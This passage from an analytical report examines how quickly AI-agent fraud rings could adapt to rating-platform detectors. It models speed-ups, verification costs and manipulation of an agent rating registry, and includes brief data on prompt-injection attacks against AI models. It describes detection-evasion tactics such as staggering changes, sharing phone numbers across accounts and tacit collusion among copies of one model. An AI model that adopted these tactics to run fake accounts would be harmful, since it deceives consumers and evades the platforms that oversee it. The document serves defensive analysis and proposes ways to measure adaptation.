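An agent that learns why the platform suspended it can tell every other agent within seconds. Ren and colleagues tested something close to this in their simulated social network. In each of five rounds, they removed a fifth of the fraudsters and showed the rest what their banned accomplices had posted. The share of fraudsters that the detector recognized fell from about 90 to about 75 percent.

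This is direct evidence that AI agents became harder to detect over repeated rounds, but only weak evidence that they learned. There were only 10 fraudsters, and the most conspicuous ones may have been removed first, which would lower the detection rate even if the others learned nothing. The detector also read posts rather than searching the graph. After five rounds, it still caught three-quarters of the fraudsters and removed no honest users.

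AI agents benefit from sharing information only to the extent that the information is useful. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) tested attacks on AI code reviewers. Attackers who saw the reviewer's full comments succeeded 33 times, those who learned only where the problem was succeeded 25 times, and those who got only a verdict succeeded 19 times. When an account is suspended, the agent running it usually gets little more than a verdict.

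A wrong explanation spreads among AI agents as quickly as a right one. If every agent in a ring accepts the same mistaken diagnosis, the ring might lose all its accounts as a result. Human fake reviewers with conflicting theories in effect run different experiments, and some of them will be right by luck.

### Changing every account together

Software can already change how many accounts behave quickly. The services on Instagram cut back as soon as Instagram began to block follows. An AI agent could also make changes that nobody had programmed in advance. It could rewrite the posting schedule, targets and camouflage for every account in one afternoon, whereas an organiser on Dianping has to persuade dozens of reviewers to change their habits.

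However, changing every account at once also leaves a trace. If 200 accounts that always posted in the evening all switch to random hours on the same Tuesday, the switch itself is a kind of lockstep behavior. The ring can avoid this by spreading the change over a week or two, but then it loses most of the time it saved.

### A model of the speed-up

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a human ring takes 14 days to adapt: one to notice the loss, four to find the cause, four to devise a new tactic and five to introduce it.

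| Ring | Notice | Diagnose | Redesign | Deploy | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ring | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 days | – |
| Agents diagnose and redesign instantly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 days | 2.3 times |
| Agents also deploy in half a day | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 days | 9.3 times |

Even if AI agents completed the two thinking stages instantly, the ring would adapt only 2.3 times as fast, because the other stages take six of the 14 days. The much larger speedup in the last row depends on the ring having accounts ready to use.

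If the platform waits 10 days before it removes fake ratings, both rings have to wait too, so the human ring takes 24 days and the agents take 11.5. The speed-up drops from 9.3 times to 2.1 times.

The delay counts again each time the ring has to try something on the live platform and wait for the result before it can plan the next trial. With *n* such waits, the speed-up is

(14 + 10*n*) / (1.5 + 10*n*)

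| 10-day waits | Human ring | Agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 days | 1.5 days | 9.3 times |
| 1 | 24 days | 11.5 days | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 34 days | 21.5 days | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 64 days | 51.5 days | 1.2 times |

The table assumes that both rings need the same number of waits, which is the weakest part of the case against a large speed-up. If agents can rule out bad tactics on a rebuilt detector and need only one live trial where people need five, they take 11.5 days instead of 64 and are 5.6 times as fast. They could also run many live trials at once if they have enough accounts to lose. How fast agents adapt therefore depends more on how many live trials offline testing can replace than on how quickly they think.

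Even a modest speed-up can be valuable to a ring. Suppose the platform changes its detector every 30 days and the ring achieves nothing until it has adapted. With one 10-day delay, the human ring is effective for six days out of 30 and the agents for 18.5, about three times as long, although they adapt only 2.1 times as fast. If the platform changed its detector every 10 days, neither ring would ever catch up. (Delayed removal is somewhat kinder to rings than this, since their ratings still mislead people until they disappear.)

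### What intelligence does not speed up

AI agents can't shorten every delay. Two of the app reviewers let new accounts age for a month or two before using them, and an AI agent that did the same would have to wait just as long. In the illustration, if both rings have to wait 30 days for replacement accounts and face no other delay, the human ring takes 44 days and the AI ring takes 31.5, a speed-up of 1.4 times.

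But accounts can age in parallel. A thousand accounts take no longer to age than one, and a ring that registers a new batch every week will have a month-old batch ready every week after the first month. Waiting for accounts to age therefore slows a ring mainly at the start, or after a platform has found and closed its reserve accounts.

Agents have a harder time building up reputation in advance if it has to come from honest people. An agent can write 50 ordinary restaurant reviews in minutes, so a rank based only on the number of reviews offers little protection. If each agent has to complete 10 jobs for honest clients before its ratings count, a ring of 1,000 agents has to find 10,000 such jobs and do them well enough to satisfy the clients.

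If each account can post only one rating a week, the 20 accounts in the running example need 10 weeks to post their 200 ratings, but 200 accounts need only one week. Like other per-account limits, this one slows a ring only if accounts are expensive.

Identity checks are meant to make fake accounts expensive, but the usual one, verification by text message, is cheap to pass. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025: $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. At the worldwide average for Amazon, $0.12, verifying a thousand fake accounts costs $120.

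Even these prices can overstate a ring's costs, because one phone number may serve several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, compare the two cases. If a number costs K and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has further costs of *c*, then *g* accounts cost

*g*(K + *c*) with a separate number for each, and

K⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc* with shared numbers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a number costs $5 and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another $1 to set up. A platform that expects 1,000 accounts to cost $6,000 is wrong by a factor of three, because the ring pays only $2,000. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were too high by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A sufficiently low limit on accounts per number removes the saving without charging more to a person with one account.

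Agents can reduce *c*, which includes the work of filling in profiles and making accounts look real, but they can't reduce the price of the number. Stronger checks raise the part of the cost that agents can't reduce. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify online identities, gives what it calls rough estimates of $200 for a fake ID and $1,500 a month to rent a physical address. If a check requires somebody to appear in person, the ring also has to pay people to do that.

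Finally, how fast a ring can learn depends on how often the platform produces results. If a detector runs once a week, the ring gets feedback once a week. Conference reviewers usually bid once a year, so a ring that has to wait for the next conference to see whether a new tactic works needs 379 days with human planning and 366.5 days with agents.

### Raters created by the thousand

An existing rating system for AI agents has almost none of these limits. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where agents can register and others can rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from its launch in late January 2026 to mid-May. The study counted more than 170,000 registrations, up to 182 of them in a single transaction. Most were placeholders, and only 3 to 15 percent, depending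 on the blockchain, had valid details and a working service.

The only rule against false ratings is that an agent's owner or authorized operator can't rate it, and either can get around that with a second address. Raters need no minimum age, earlier transaction or proof of identity. A typical agent needed one top rating to score above 90 out of 100, and the median fee for posting a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, or 259 times the cost of changing its score.

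Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated raters by tracing where each address had first received money. On this evidence they flagged 59 to 91 percent of raters. Without the flagged ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left. Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, because unrelated customers of one exchange could get their first money from the same address. But many of the largest groups also moved from agent to agent with the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

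The manipulation didn't require many raters. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 addresses posted all 29,444 ratings. Because nothing limited how much one address could post, the rings had no reason to create thousands of addresses or to adapt. The speed of adaptation matters only where a platform enforces a limit worth getting around.

Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each funding source, requiring proof of a real transaction and making ratings more expensive the more influence they have, but they haven't tested these measures. Proof of a transaction seems the easiest for a closed ring to satisfy, because members who pay each other keep the money within the ring and lose only the fees. Caps per funding source should work better, since a thousand new addresses with the same funder would have no more influence than a single address. Potential losses may also grow. *AgentValve* (2026)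 warns that an agent that bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score can put an unlimited sum at risk.

If creating raters costs almost nothing, minimum account ages and per-account limits do little to slow a ring after the first few weeks. The ring is still limited by things it can't multiply by copying software, such as money, verified people, honest clients and the platform's timetable.

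### Copies of one model

A ring of 20 agents running on the same model may be easier to recognize than a ring of 20 people, because the agents may choose similar words, times and camouflage. If all 20 independently pick the same 10 products as cover, their camouflage makes the ring denser instead of hiding it.

The operator can mix models or give each account different instructions, and honest accounts may use the same models. Suppose every ring member runs on a certain model, and so do 30 percent of honest accounts. Recognizing that model multiplies the odds that an account belongs to the ring by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If rings are rare, a platform that acted on this evidence alone would mostly accuse honest users.

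Similar agents may also be able to collude without exchanging messages. Copies with the same information and goal may expect each other to act alike, and could start to favour each other's work without an agreement. This would matter most in a closed ring whose agents belong to different owners, because a single operator who controls all the accounts doesn't need them to collude this way.

Colluding without communicating still leaves a trace in the graph, and it makes hiding harder because identical copies of an agent need some way to divide up rating times and camouflage. They could choose camouflage at random, but giving each customer exactly 20 ratings would require someone to keep count.

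### Defenders with the same agents

A platform can use the same agents to attack its own detector before a ring does. *Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a defence should at least test it against automated attack research. Agents can also build detectors. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that examines a fraud dataset, chooses a suitable algorithm and repeatedly improves the code. It outperformed human experts in its developers' tests, but those tests did not include fraudsters who reacted to it.

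Defenders can make progress, as shown by defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with 10 and 63 percent with 100. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for the newer model. The two tests may not be the same, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

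Against Opus 4.5, attackers who can try 100 times succeed 13 times as often as those who can try once. Their success rate is still well below the 99 percent they would reach if every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, so persistence has diminishing returns. A ring loses accounts as it keeps trying, while someone testing a chatbot may lose almost nothing.

Unlike a ring, the platform has the full graph and the real thresholds, and it can test a change against last year's data without waiting. But it also has to avoid harming honest users, which a ring can ignore. An agent might find a gap overnight, but fixing it could take weeks if staff have to check whom the fix would wrongly flag.

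Many organisations are also slow to adopt new tools. In a survey of anti-fraud professionals by the software company SAS and a professional association, a quarter of organisations used machine learning against fraud, up from 18 percent in 2024, and 84 percent named budgets as an obstacle (Biometric Update, *Fraudsters are exploiting generative AI faster than organizations can respond*). Large rating platforms are probably well ahead of this average, since Facebook was running CopyCatch by 2013.

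### Forecasts of AI-driven fraud

Published forecasts mostly predict a steep rise in fraud, but they cover money lost to scams, not how fast rings adapt. Many also come from companies that sell fraud protection.

*Autonomous AI agents could drive 90% of fraud by 2028* (Mitchell, 2026) takes the prediction in its title from Incode, an identity verification company. Incode's *How AI agents are fueling a record surge in fraud losses* puts reported US fraud losses at $20.4 billion in 2025. It projects losses of $155.3 billion if attackers do 10 times as much of the work they can already automate, and $380.1 billion if they do 25 times as much. Both projections match a calculation in which 73 percent of the 2025 losses grow in proportion to the attackers' work and the rest stay the same. That calculation does not account for better defences, warier victims or any of the limits described above.

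Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them* cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, growing 32 percent a year. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) says the US Federal Trade Commission recorded losses of $15.9 billion for 2025, up 27 percent from 2024, which is close to the forecast rate. But this total covers all reported fraud and doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

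Surveys mainly measure worry. Biometric Update's *Digital trust under threat from advanced fraud, AI agents* describes a survey by the fraud prevention company BioCatch, in which 84 percent of bank risk and fraud managers expected AI agents to become their industry's greatest exploitable weakness within a year. Eighty percent said an AI agent had already attacked their organisation, though it is unclear how they could tell an agent from an ordinary script.

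### Measuring adaptation time directly

Researchers could answer much of this question on a simulated rating platform, without harming anyone. They would fill it with honest ratings from real data, give a ring a fixed number of customers and accounts, and let it work until the number of surviving fake ratings was stable. They would then change the detector without warning and record how long the ring took to return to, for example, 80 percent of that stable number.

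The ring's logs could show when it noticed the loss, when it first identified the right cause, when it settled on a tactic that worked, and when it had changed all its accounts. These measured times would replace the invented numbers in the model. Calculating the speed-up would also require human teams to face the same changes with the same tools and accounts, as a baseline.

One control group would be a ring whose detector never changes. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests another. It tests AI systems that defend against fraud messages, comparing an attacker who adapts to the defender's reactions with one who follows a fixed script. Similarly, a second ring could replay the changes that an adaptive ring made in an earlier run against a different detector. If the second ring recovered as quickly as the adaptive one, the recovery would be due to random variation rather than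 learning.

The most informative step would be to repeat every run with no feedback delay and with a 10-day delay. If agents save time mainly by thinking faster, the delay should sharply shrink their lead over the human teams, as it does in the model, from 9.3 to 2.1. If they can replace live trials with offline ones, most of the lead should remain. Researchers could test this further by giving only some rings the detector's published paper and code.

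Some rings would never recover, and leaving them out would make adaptation look faster than it is. The results should include the share of rings that recovered within a set period, such as 60 days, and the number of accounts each ring used up. Because a platform could stop any ring by suspending everyone, the results should also include the number of honest users the detector flagged.
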